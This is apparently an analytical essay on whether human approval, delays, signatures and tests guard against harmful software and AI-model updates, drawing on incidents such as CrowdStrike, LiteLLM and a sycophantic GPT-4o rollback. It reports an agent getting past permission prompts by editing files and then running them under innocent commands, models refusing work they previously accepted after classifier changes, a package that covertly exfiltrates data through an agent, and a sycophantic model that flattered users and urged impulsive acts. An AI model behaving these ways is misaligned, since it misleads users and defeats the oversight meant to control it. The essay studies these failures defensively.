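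Waiting a week to update would not have protected users against either attack, though much longer delays did protect some. An Orion customer who had installed nothing since February 2020 would have avoided the backdoor, but by December would also have missed ten months of security fixes.

### CrowdStrike and the files that nobody could delay

The most disruptive faulty update of recent years came from the security company CrowdStrike. Its Falcon sensor watches for attacks on a computer. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor program and separately sends out small content files that define the suspicious behaviour it looks for.

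At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a new version of one of these content files, Channel File 291. The new content required the sensor to compare 21 values, but the sensor program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier content of this type had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read a value there. CrowdStrike's automated checker missed the mismatch because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

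CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Many computers crashed on every restart before they could receive the corrected file, so technicians had to start them in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

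Some of these customers had deliberately kept the sensor one or two versions behind the latest, using a setting CrowdStrike offered. The setting covered only the program, so they received the content file at the same time as everyone else. Content files were exempt because they describe new methods of attack and are less useful if they arrive late. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content files in stages, first to a small group of devices and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

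The approval gate for the invoice agent has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover the safety classifiers around the hosted model. A change to those classifiers can make the agent refuse work it previously accepted, though it can't crash the company's server the way Channel File 291 crashed Windows.

Customers can miss faults even when they test an update. In July 2026, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke prompt caching for some Claude Code customers. Prompt caching saves money by reusing text the model has already processed, and LiteLLM reports that affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The agent's answers remained correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have passed.

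LiteLLM's version 1.100.0 failed only when a model supplier kept rejecting requests while a database called Redis was also unreachable. This unusual combination made the gateway's memory use grow until servers crashed, which happened to one customer in two waves between 7 and 9 September. A one-line change intended to mask credentials in the program's records caused the fault. LiteLLM's developers fixed it in the code for the next version on 3 September, but two days later they labelled 1.100.0 stable without the fix, so a customer who waited for the stable label would still have received the fault.

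### An update that took away offline use

Echelon sells internet-connected exercise bikes, treadmills and rowing machines. These machines had worked offline and with other apps, but in July 2025 owners found that new firmware required them to contact Echelon's servers before they would work. Roberto Viola, who develops QZ, an app that connects exercise machines to other companies' fitness services, explained that the server now sent a temporary key each time a machine started. Without that key, an owner could not begin even a basic workout, and QZ could no longer connect.

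The firmware worked as Echelon had designed it, and no attacker was involved. A signature check would confirm that the update was genuine, and the new lock would presumably have passed Echelon's own tests. A programmer later found a way around the lock but did not release his tool, because US copyright law restricts software that bypasses digital locks. Owners who had already updated therefore had no easy way to undo the change.

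Unwanted updates are harder to define than malicious or faulty ones because users have different interests. Someone who exercises only with Echelon's online classes may hardly notice the loss of offline use. Model updates can cause similar disagreements, since one customer may rely on behaviour that another wants the supplier to remove. An owner who refused Echelon's firmware to keep offline use would also have missed any security fix in the same package.

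### Which safeguards would have worked

The table below compares five safeguards, each used alone. The test runs for one day on a separate machine, with ordinary use but no monitoring of network traffic. The week's wait is a cooldown, a fixed delay between an update's release and its installation. The comparison assumes that the customer hears about any problem found in that time. The approver is an administrator who reads the release notes but not the code. She decides the same day, so that the benefits of waiting aren't credited to her judgement.

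On these assumptions, waiting a week would have stopped the harm in four of the seven incidents, more than any other safeguard. The approver could have stopped only the Echelon update, and only if someone had told her what it would take away. These are well-known incidents, chosen because they differ, so the count doesn't show how often each safeguard works in general. Each judgement rests on the source named in its entry or, where none is named, on inference from the facts of the case.

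| Incident | Release notes | Test installation | A week's wait | Signature check | Human approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Possibly; GitHub had no release page for either version | Yes for 1.82.8, which crashed machines; probably not for 1.82.7 | Yes; PyPI recommends a cooldown against such attacks | No; LiteLLM adopted signed proof of origin only afterwards | No |
| axios, March 2026 | No | Unlikely; United Nations University warns that the installed files look clean | Yes; the versions were online for about three hours | Yes, if it also required the usual publishing route | No |
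| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No | Unlikely | Yes; PyPI quarantined it in under two hours | No; LiteLLM's own pipeline signed it | No; the attacker also passed LiteLLM's internal approval |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | No; the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks | No; it went undetected for months | No; the signature was genuine | No |
| xz, 2024 | No | Unlikely; the visible sign was a half-second delay | No; discovery took 34 days | No; the attacker was an authorised publisher | No |
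| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Yes, but customers could not hold the file back to test it | Yes, but the delay setting did not cover the file | No; the file came from CrowdStrike | No; customers had no approval gate for these files |
| Echelon, 2025 | Only if they disclosed the loss of offline use | Yes, if the tester used the machine offline | No; the change was intentional and stayed in place | No; the firmware came from Echelon | Yes, if she knew about the change and could refuse it |

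## Whether the person asked to approve can judge the update

In the seven incidents compared, the human approver could have stopped only the Echelon update. An approver with more knowledge, time or equipment might catch more. There are also reasons to ask a person other than catching harm, because people use "approval" for several different acts.

### Four meanings of approval

Suppose the administrator approves the update to the invoice agent. She may be confirming that it came from the supplier, but the updater can verify this from the signature before it shows her the notice, so her approval adds no further evidence of where the update came from.

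The person asked to approve an update may be reviewing it for harm, which is what people usually mean when they call approval a safeguard. To do this, she has to predict whether the new version will leave the company worse off than the old one would, and her prediction can turn out to be wrong.

The person asked to approve an update may be giving consent, meaning permission to change something that belongs to her or her employer. Consent doesn't require expertise. An electrician should ask before rewiring someone's kitchen, even if the owner knows nothing about wiring and the work would be excellent. Echelon's customers likewise had reason to complain, whether or not they could have foreseen the problem, because the firmware removed a function of machines they had paid for. A supplier may therefore have a duty to ask owners for consent even when their review wouldn't catch any problems. The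 supplier needs to tell them what they would gain and lose, which it can do for any change it intends.

Consent also has limits. For *Smart Home Updates*, Haney and Furman (2020) interviewed 40 smart home users. Eight used devices that somebody else administered, and the administrator's approval of an update doesn't show that these users agreed to it. A device with an unpatched security flaw can also endanger strangers, so an owner has a weaker claim to refuse a security fix than to refuse a redesign. Many people would also rather not be asked each time. In *IoT Software Updates*, Veed, Daftary and colleagues surveyed 52 people, most of whom had phones in mind, and found that 65% favoured automatic updates.

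An administrator who approves an update may also be accepting responsibility for the result. This can be useful, because it gives a named person a reason to check the backups and to be there when the system restarts. But it is unfair to blame her for harm she had no means of detecting, and if her approval excuses the supplier, the approval step mainly protects the supplier. Large organisations may also divide the work. Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, studied an Australian state health agency that had outsourced the patching of its operating systems and related applications to two IT companies. Under such an arrangement, the person who approves a patch may work for a different employer from the person who installs it or the person who answers for a failure on a hospital ward.

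Evidence about one of these acts doesn't settle questions about the others. A supplier that shows its users overlook most harmful updates has a good argument against relying on their review, but it hasn't shown that it may alter their property without asking.

### What review depends on

Review stops a harmful update only if all of the following are true:

1. The approver receives information that would reveal the harm.
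2. She understands the information.
3. She pays attention to it when she decides.
4. She can refuse at a cost she can bear.
5. She decides in time for the decision to help.

The approver stops a harmful update only if all five conditions hold, so a small weakness in each can let most harmful updates through. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in four out of five cases in which the earlier ones hold. The approver then stops about 33% of harmful updates. If the information reveals the harm in only one case in ten, with the other figures unchanged, she stops about 4%. Training and attention can't raise her success rate above the share of harmful updates that the information she is given would reveal.

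Reviewers also refuse good updates by mistake. If one update in 1,000 is harmful, and the approver stops a third of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, she refuses about 30 sound updates for every harmful one she stops. That may be worthwhile if the sound ones only rearrange menus and the harmful one would have stolen the company's passwords, but it isn't if the 30 include fixes for flaws that anyone on the internet can exploit.

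### What the notice reveals

An approver who relies on the supplier's notice can't easily detect most kinds of harm. Attackers who control a release won't describe their code in the notice, and a supplier can't warn of a mistake it hasn't noticed. The supplier does know when it has made a change the approver wouldn't want, but the notice will reveal that change only if the supplier chooses to disclose it.

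Ordinary notices often contain even less information. For *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 non-technical graduate students who used Windows 7. They concluded that most updates gave users little or no information about what would happen after they clicked "Install". Users could accept blindly, research the update or refuse it, and some refused because that seemed least risky. Some of the smart home owners whom Haney and Furman interviewed also felt unable to judge how urgent an update was, because the manufacturer hadn't said what it was for.

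People then look for other clues. In *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices*, Fassl, Neumayr and colleagues showed 91 people in Germany five invented update notices, for a phone's operating system, a phone app, a dishwasher, a car and self-lacing shoes. One participant took a notice's green colour as a sign that the update was unimportant. Another reasoned that an update they could postpone was apparently not important. Some thought updates that took longer to install mattered more.

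The supplier controls all of these clues. Fassl and colleagues suggest using them, for instance by offering fewer ways to postpone an important update and making it take longer to install. This might persuade more people to install security fixes, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a sound update from a harmful one. An attacker who had taken over the release process could presumably use the same clues.

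### What users understand

*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people know what their own computers are doing. It compares interviews and survey answers from 37 Windows 7 users with the update records on their laptops. The participants match those of *Betrayed by Updates* in number, age and sex, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people and aren't independent evidence.

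Of the 37 users, 28 were wrong about either their update setting or when their computer installed updates. Fourteen thought Windows only notified them of updates, when it installed them overnight. Two thought automatic updating was on when it was off. The researchers could identify what 35 users wanted their computers to do, and 21 of those computers did something else. Twelve of the 21 were more secure than the user intended, and nine were less secure. Better controls would therefore have helped some users make their computers more secure and others make theirs less secure.

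Eight users who wanted to install updates at a convenient time never did, and Windows eventually installed them automatically. If Windows had been unable to do so without their approval, the security holes on their computers would presumably have stayed open. But three users who had deliberately switched to notification because they disliked forced restarts understood the setting and installed their updates by hand, though more slowly. The study is small and old, and it excluded people with technical training, so it can't show how common these errors are today.

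Wash and colleagues suspect that automation causes some of the confusion, because people who rarely make decisions about updates have little chance to learn how. If so, users who judge updates poorly now might improve if suppliers asked them more often. Fassl and colleagues looked for such an effect and found little sign of it. Participants with automatic updates gave much the same answers as the others about when they would install an update and how they would improve the notice. However, only ten of the 91 participants had turned off automatic app updates, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

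Users often don't know why a program needs updating. One of Vaniea and colleagues' interviewees never updated Adobe Reader because he couldn't see what an update could do for a program that displays documents. Document viewers were then the third most common route for attacks on Windows computers. Java, the second most common, works in the background for other programs, and several interviewees noticed only its constant update prompts. One removed it, reinstalled it when a website required it, and threatened to delete it again if another prompt appeared.

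Smart home owners may find updates even harder to judge, because the devices run mostly out of sight. In Haney and Furman's 2019 interviews, only five of the 40 participants connected updates with security. Some confused updates to the phone app that controls a device with updates to the device itself. Of the 40 participants, 95% had a university degree. The interviews covered many other subjects, so some people may have known about the connection to security without mentioning it.

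People can value updates in general without being able to judge a particular one. Haney and Furman (2023) surveyed 412 smart home users in the United States and found that they overwhelmingly regarded updates as important and urgent. According to *Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices*, by the same researchers, the share of these users who called updates important ranged from 77% for lighting to 90% for security devices such as cameras and locks. Yet for every type of device, fewer than half worried that the manufacturer would stop supporting it, which would normally end the updates.

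In the German study, many people couldn't imagine what an update to a household device would change. On average, participants rated the importance of the dishwasher update at 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the car update and 3.7 for the phone's operating system update. Still, 43% said they would install the dishwasher update at once, while 26% would postpone it and 21% would never install it. The notices were imaginary, so people may behave differently at home. But if they behave as they said, a maker could collect many approvals with little review.

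### Attention and the permission-prompt trial

The largest test of whether people notice danger at an approval step comes from AI agents that request permission before they act. By default, Claude Code used to request permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces most requests with a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks actions it flags as dangerous.

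Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two methods. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who believed they were joining a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

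Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of this table can be calculated from Anthropic's count of the commands that only one of the two methods stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Counting the testers' refusals as well as auto mode's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers who saw every request would therefore have added almost nothing to the automated check. The trial didn't test whether people do better when they see only the few requests that a classifier flags as suspicious.

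Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But even early on they missed about five in six, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and asking less often wouldn't by itself make people good reviewers.

The often-quoted approval rate of 97% comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, not from the trial. It is weaker evidence than the trial because most commands are harmless, and even a perfectly careful user would approve most of them. The trial is also limited because its testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests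 for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have blocked hidden malicious instructions.

People seem to do better when they know they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats. This rate isn't directly comparable with that of Anthropic's testers, because the players chose to take part and saw different commands. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the testers could have recognised a dangerous command if they had expected one. Players also disagreed about some requests because they lacked context. For example, letting an agent read a certain settings file is risky only for people who keep passwords or keys in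 it.

Approving commands is only partly comparable to approving updates. Claude Code users may face dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, while a company may need to approve only a few packages a week, so fatigue should be less of a problem with updates. Refusing a command also does little harm, since the agent can usually try something else, whereas refusing an update may leave a security vulnerability unfixed. And an approver often has hours or days to consider an update, rather than seconds.

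People approving updates see less of what they are approving, however. The dangerous commands in the trial were plain to see on the screen, but a malicious update can contain thousands of changed lines behind a one-sentence notice. Willison gives an intermediate example, in which a third-party package instructs the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them secretly sends out the user's data. The command looks routine, and the harm is in a package the approver hasn't seen. Most malicious updates are like this, so approvers of updates could pay better attention than Anthropic's testers and still catch fewer attacks.

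### The cost and timing of a refusal

An approver who suspects a problem must also be able to act on it, but refusing an update keeps the old version in use, along with any known security flaws. Dissanayake and colleagues recall, for example, that the WannaCry malware brought down several critical systems at hospitals in Britain's National Health Service through a flaw for which a patch was already available.

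Refusing an update also becomes riskier over time, because later releases usually contain the change that the user rejected. Vaniea and colleagues' interviewees strongly disliked version 11 of Apple's iTunes, which rearranged the program. One found that she could no longer manage the songs on her old iPod, and she refused every iTunes update from then on. Apple had fixed 163 security flaws in version 10.7 alone, mostly in the part that displays web pages, so someone who stops updating can soon accumulate many known vulnerabilities. The interviewees didn't connect iTunes with security. Their refusals were reasonable responses to the harm they had experienced, but also blocked fixes for security risks they didn't know about.

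An approver who decides quickly also has less information. Attackers reached the Langflow decoys within 20 hours of disclosure, so an approver may need to decide the same day. But the best evidence that a release is malicious often comes from other people after they have installed or scanned it, as happened with LiteLLM in March.

Some users already wait for such reports. One of Vaniea and colleagues' interviewees skipped a version of iTunes because other people had complained about it online. In the German study, only people who preferred manual updates said they wanted to wait for other users' experiences. Waiting can be sensible, but the protection comes from the delay and from the problems other people discover. A fixed cooldown could provide much of that protection without asking anyone to judge the update.

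### Rare decisions by trained reviewers

Defenders of approval can reply that these studies tested it under the worst conditions. The participants were mostly ordinary users who were given poor notices, or programmers who were interrupted repeatedly. A company could instead ask its supplier to separate security fixes from other changes, group those other changes into a few decisions, and give these to a trained reviewer with a test system.

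There is some evidence for this view. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. A plan is probably easier to assess because it explains what the agent intends to do. But users may reject plans because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't show that they detect more danger. Some participants in the German study also thought rare notices deserved more attention than frequent ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in auto mode.

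A test system helps mainly because the reviewer no longer depends on the supplier's description. The administrator could give the new invoice agent last month's invoices, compare its proposed payments with the ones the company made, and check whether it contacts unfamiliar addresses. She could also measure its running costs, which would have revealed the LiteLLM fault that doubled or tripled some customers' spending. Testing still can't detect a backdoor that stays inactive until after the test, as SolarWinds' did. If the update replaces the model, she also has to compare two models whose answers may differ in ways that no short test covers.

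Many organisations don't work under such good conditions. According to Veed and colleagues' summary of a 2024 survey by Jenkins and others, dedicated test environments are less common among system administrators than people assume. The 17 practitioners whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed in late 2021 had an average of 22 years' experience in patch management, but some worked in teams with many servers to look after. One team of five managed 1,800 servers, and a team of 17 managed 3,000. The researchers set out to find where an automated process still needs a person, not to measure how many bad patches experienced staff catch, so the interviews can't show whether such staff's judgement is reliable.

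Surveys by DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and run software, raise doubts about whether formal approval from outside a team makes software changes more reliable. Teams that needed an outside manager or board to approve their changes tended to deliver software more slowly, and DORA found no sign that their changes failed less often.

This correlation can't show that approval caused the delay or that removing it would be safe. Organisations may introduce approval boards because their systems are old, fragile or heavily regulated, and those conditions could themselves slow delivery and cause failures. If the boards did prevent some failures, they might only have brought a risky organisation down to the average failure rate. DORA's respondents also reported on changes to software their own organisations delivered. A board that approves the work of colleagues, who can explain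 it, has a different task from an administrator who receives a finished package from a supplier.

None of these studies measured how many harmful updates trained reviewers refuse when a few are mixed into a series. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's design by having reviewers handle genuine updates for several weeks on isolated machines, with their usual tools, and altering a small number of packages without saying which. They would also have to count wrongly refused updates, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every attack. Trained reviewers could plausibly do much better than Anthropic's testers, but without such a trial nobody can say by how much.

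### Approval of an exact version

Even a perfect review covers only what the reviewer examined. Suppose that in June the administrator tests an online currency converter that the invoice agent uses. The converter takes an amount and returns it in euros, and she approves it. In September, the converter's operator changes the tool's description to specify the whole invoice as input, including the customer's name and bank details. If the company's software records only that she approved "the currency converter", the agent may start to send this information without new approval.

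Permission requests have the same weakness. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue* points out that an agent may be able to edit files without approval and then ask permission to run them with an innocent-looking command, such as "npm run build", which builds a program. The user sees the same command as before, even though the agent may have changed the files that determine what it does. Users can make this problem worse by granting standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules named only a program such as Python, which can run any code. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

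An approval should therefore identify the exact content that the person reviewed. A version number may not be enough, because some systems let a publisher attach the same label to different files, and a label such as "latest" is meant to be reassigned to newer versions. A cryptographic hash solves this problem for files. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The updater can store the hash when the administrator approves a package, recalculate it before installation, and stop if the two differ. The record also has to cover the other packages that the program installs, or an approved program could still install an unapproved version of LiteLLM.

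This strictness means more decisions, because every small correction to a tool creates a new version. If each one triggers a request, the administrator may, like Anthropic's testers, approve changes she barely reads. The software can reduce her work by showing only what differs from the version she approved and highlighting changes that give a tool new data or powers. She can also approve certain kinds of change in advance. In the converter's case, the useful alert is that a tool that used to receive an amount now requests bank details.

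A hash offers less protection when the tool runs on someone else's server. The company can hash the converter's published description and notice if it changes, but it can't inspect the program that handles the requests. If the converter had needed whole invoices from the start, its operator could start copying them in September without changing the description. The administrator can't approve an exact version of a hosted tool like that. She can only decide whether she trusts the operator and how much data the agent may send.

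## Updates that change how a model behaves

A hash can show that a model file has changed, but not how the new model will behave. For ordinary program code, a developer can list the changed lines and explain what each does. Retraining adjusts a model's weights, often billions of numbers at once, and no single number holds a rule such as "never pay an invoice twice". Comparing the old and new files would produce an enormous list of small numerical differences, which nobody could turn into a reliable list of changed behaviours.

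Suppliers can say what they meant an update to change, but they can't be sure nothing else changed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. An approver who read an accurate notice about answer length would have had no reason to expect that increase.

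The documentation for a model's interface doesn't reveal such changes either. tianpan.co's *API Design for AI-Powered Endpoints* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, points out that a model can start to refuse requests it used to accept, or reason in a different style, while the documented interface stays the same. A program that reads the model's reasoning and acts on it can then fail without an error message.

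### What an approver can compare

Since the administrator can't read the change, she has to compare what the old and new models do on a fixed set of tasks, such as last month's invoices. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both and compare outputs, response times and costs before switching. It has scheduled its own platform for such tests to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

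Fixed tests are easy to repeat, but they reveal only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include. The tests also have to stay the same. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's published results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It had also revised some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and published new results for Astra on the revised versions. A customer who compared one model's score on the old test with another's on the new one would partly be measuring the change in the test.

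A model may word the same correct answer differently each time, so many differences between two versions' answers don't matter. The administrator is more interested in how often each version fails, and measuring that requires a definition of failure and many trials.

She can also have both models propose payments for current invoices for a week, while the company sends only the ones the old model proposes. This would test the new model on types of invoice missing from the test set. A robot's new model is harder to test this way because the robot's next sensor readings depend on what it has just done, so someone has to let the new model move the arms.

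### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran fixed tests, expert trials and a small live trial before it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, but it still had to withdraw the new version within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the update, gives these details. It is largely an admission of error, so there is little reason to think OpenAI exaggerated its mistakes.

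OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the harm seems to have come from the combination, even reviewers with a complete list of the changes might not have foreseen it.

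The model generally did well on the fixed tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The few users in the live trial seemed to like the model, which isn't surprising because sycophancy pleases people. OpenAI also has experienced staff use each new model freely before a launch, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

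OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI hadn't announced the update to them in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes didn't give enough information.

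The case partly supports human review, because people who used the model freely noticed something that the measurements did not detect. But they were specialists working for the supplier, and some were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. An administrator who tested the same model on invoices would probably have noticed nothing. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to publish the known limitations of each update.

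### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the invoice agent's current model mishandles 1% of invoices, and the administrator wants to find out whether the new one mishandles 2%. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, which is the usual level. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of trials per version is:

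n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, she needs about 2,300 invoices for each version. Even then, she would have a 20% chance of missing a real doubling. Larger changes are much easier to detect, while changes in rare failures are much harder.

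| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 10% | about 100 |

A test without failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean trials are good evidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but the rate could easily be 0.5%. At that rate, a company that uses the model to handle 5,000 invoices a month would still have about 25 mistakes a month.

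A household can't run tests on this scale. A robot that does ten tasks a day would need 230 days to complete 2,300 tasks, and its maker would probably have replaced the version by then. In ten days, the owners could detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 10%, provided they had kept a record of the old version's failures. If the robot drops a pan of hot water once in 10,000 tasks, they would wait nearly three years on average to see it happen. A maker with 1,000 robots working at the same pace would collect results from 2,300 tasks in under six hours. Households therefore have good reason to ask for the maker's figures, although an average over many homes can hide a problem that occurs only in homes with steep stairs or large dogs.

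The company can do a proper comparison, since its archive contains thousands of invoices for which it already knows the correct payment. It may need fewer than 2,300 of them. If the new model repeats every mistake of the old one and adds some of its own, the company can detect a doubling of the error rate with about 800 invoices by comparing the two models' results on each one. If the models make unrelated mistakes, it still needs the full 2,300. The effort is probably worthwhile, because a rise from 1% to 2% would mean 50 extra mistakes a month. But the administrator shouldn't react to every warning. If she checks 20 separate kinds of behaviour at the 5% level, she should expect one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed.

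### Consent to a change that nobody can fully describe

*Designed In*, The Body Problem's essay about connected robots, bases an argument about consent on the difficulty of describing a behavioural update. It imagines a logistics company with 300 robots in a dozen warehouses. A reputable domestic maker sends the company a routine monthly update with a retrained model, which improved the robots' success at grasping objects by 4% in laboratory tests. If the update also slowed the robots by 12% in certain aisles, the maker's tests might not show it, and the company has no tests of its own that would.

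Consent is informed only if somebody can tell the owner what will change. The maker knows only what its tests covered, so even an honest maker can't give the owner a full description. A law requiring disclosure doesn't solve this, because nobody has the missing information. The Body Problem contrasts this with a 2017 update in which Apple deliberately slowed older iPhones without telling their owners. Apple knew what that update did, so a duty to disclose it would have been enough to inform them.

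People consent to changes whose effects nobody can list in full. A patient who agrees to take a new medicine can learn how it performed in trials and which side effects doctors know about. She also knows that other side effects may appear, and she can usually stop taking it. An owner could agree to a robot update in the same way, based on test results and the right to go back to the old version.

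The argument also seems to rule out more than consent to updates. The robot's original model came from the same kind of training, so if owners can't consent to an update, they couldn't have consented to the robot's behaviour when they bought it either. And The Body Problem itself says owners should be able to confirm that nobody has altered their robots without consent, which makes sense only if they can give it.

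The comparison with medicine holds only under certain conditions, though, and most of them are missing in The Body Problem's warehouse case. Drug trials involve patients with the relevant illness, and a regulator examines the results, whereas the robot's maker ran its own tests in its own laboratory. A patient can decline a drug, but the warehouse operator has no practical alternative to accepting the update. Returning to the old version also doesn't heal an injury or retrieve a customer's bank details from the wrong recipient. And unlike the original purchase, an update takes away knowledge people relied on, because someone who has learned over a year how the robot behaves when a child runs past can no longer count on that experience.

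The essay is therefore right that a notice and an "Install" button don't amount to informed consent, but wrong if it means informed consent is impossible. A supplier could enable it by publishing results from settings like the owner's, including the tasks on which the new version does worse, and by keeping the old version available. The owner must also be able to decline the update without losing the security fixes.

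### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

Standing instructions are easier to inspect than weights because they are ordinary text, and anyone with both versions can see which sentences changed. But a supplier can also change them within minutes for every user at once. According to an xAI statement carried by Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, someone changed the instructions of the company's Grok chatbot that replies to posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's responses that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

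xAI already required a review of such changes, but whoever made this one got around it. The company didn't name the person. As IT-Online reports, xAI then announced that it would add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to problems with Grok's answers. It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

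The added checks address the failure most directly, because a rule requiring review evidently wasn't enough while one person could still make a change alone. According to The Decoder, xAI had also blamed an earlier incident in February on a change by a former OpenAI employee. Publication gives outsiders the readable list of changes that weights can't provide, but they have to trust that the published text is the one Grok is using, and an employee who can bypass the review might bypass publication as well.

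### What pinning a hosted model covers

A dated model name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 keeps the customer on one version, so switching to another requires the customer's approval. An alias such as chat-latest works more like silent installation, because OpenAI redirects it to newer models.

Customers can't always tell from a name whether the model behind it is fixed. OpenAI lists dated versions of GPT-5.5 and several older models, but lists GPT-5.6 Sol and the GPT-6 models under undated names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* recommends snapshots for keeping behaviour consistent, yet the only name it gives is "gpt-6-astra". That name may be as fixed as a dated one, but models with undated names can change, as September's image fix to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed. OpenAI says the shorter name gpt-5.6 is an alias that sends requests to GPT-5.6 Sol.

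OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a pinned version of a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and image models, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may act faster for safety or legal reasons. Its current schedule gives users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and includes no reason for the shorter notice. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its version date. Versions that customers have trained further on their own examples shut down when the base model does.

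Even the scope of a retirement can be unclear. In a forum post titled *Clarification needed*, a developer who had pinned a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the undated name would also be retired. OpenAI's schedule includes both names, so switching to the undated one wouldn't have helped.

Customers who use the same models through other routes can get less notice. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, while leaving it available to developers. When it removed GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice, according to its *Model Support Policy*, after which requests for the old model return an error. In its schedule, DigitalOcean recommends Llama 4 Maverick as the replacement for a model it retired on 18 August 2026. It retired Maverick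 on 10 November, so customers who followed the recommendation had to switch again within twelve weeks.

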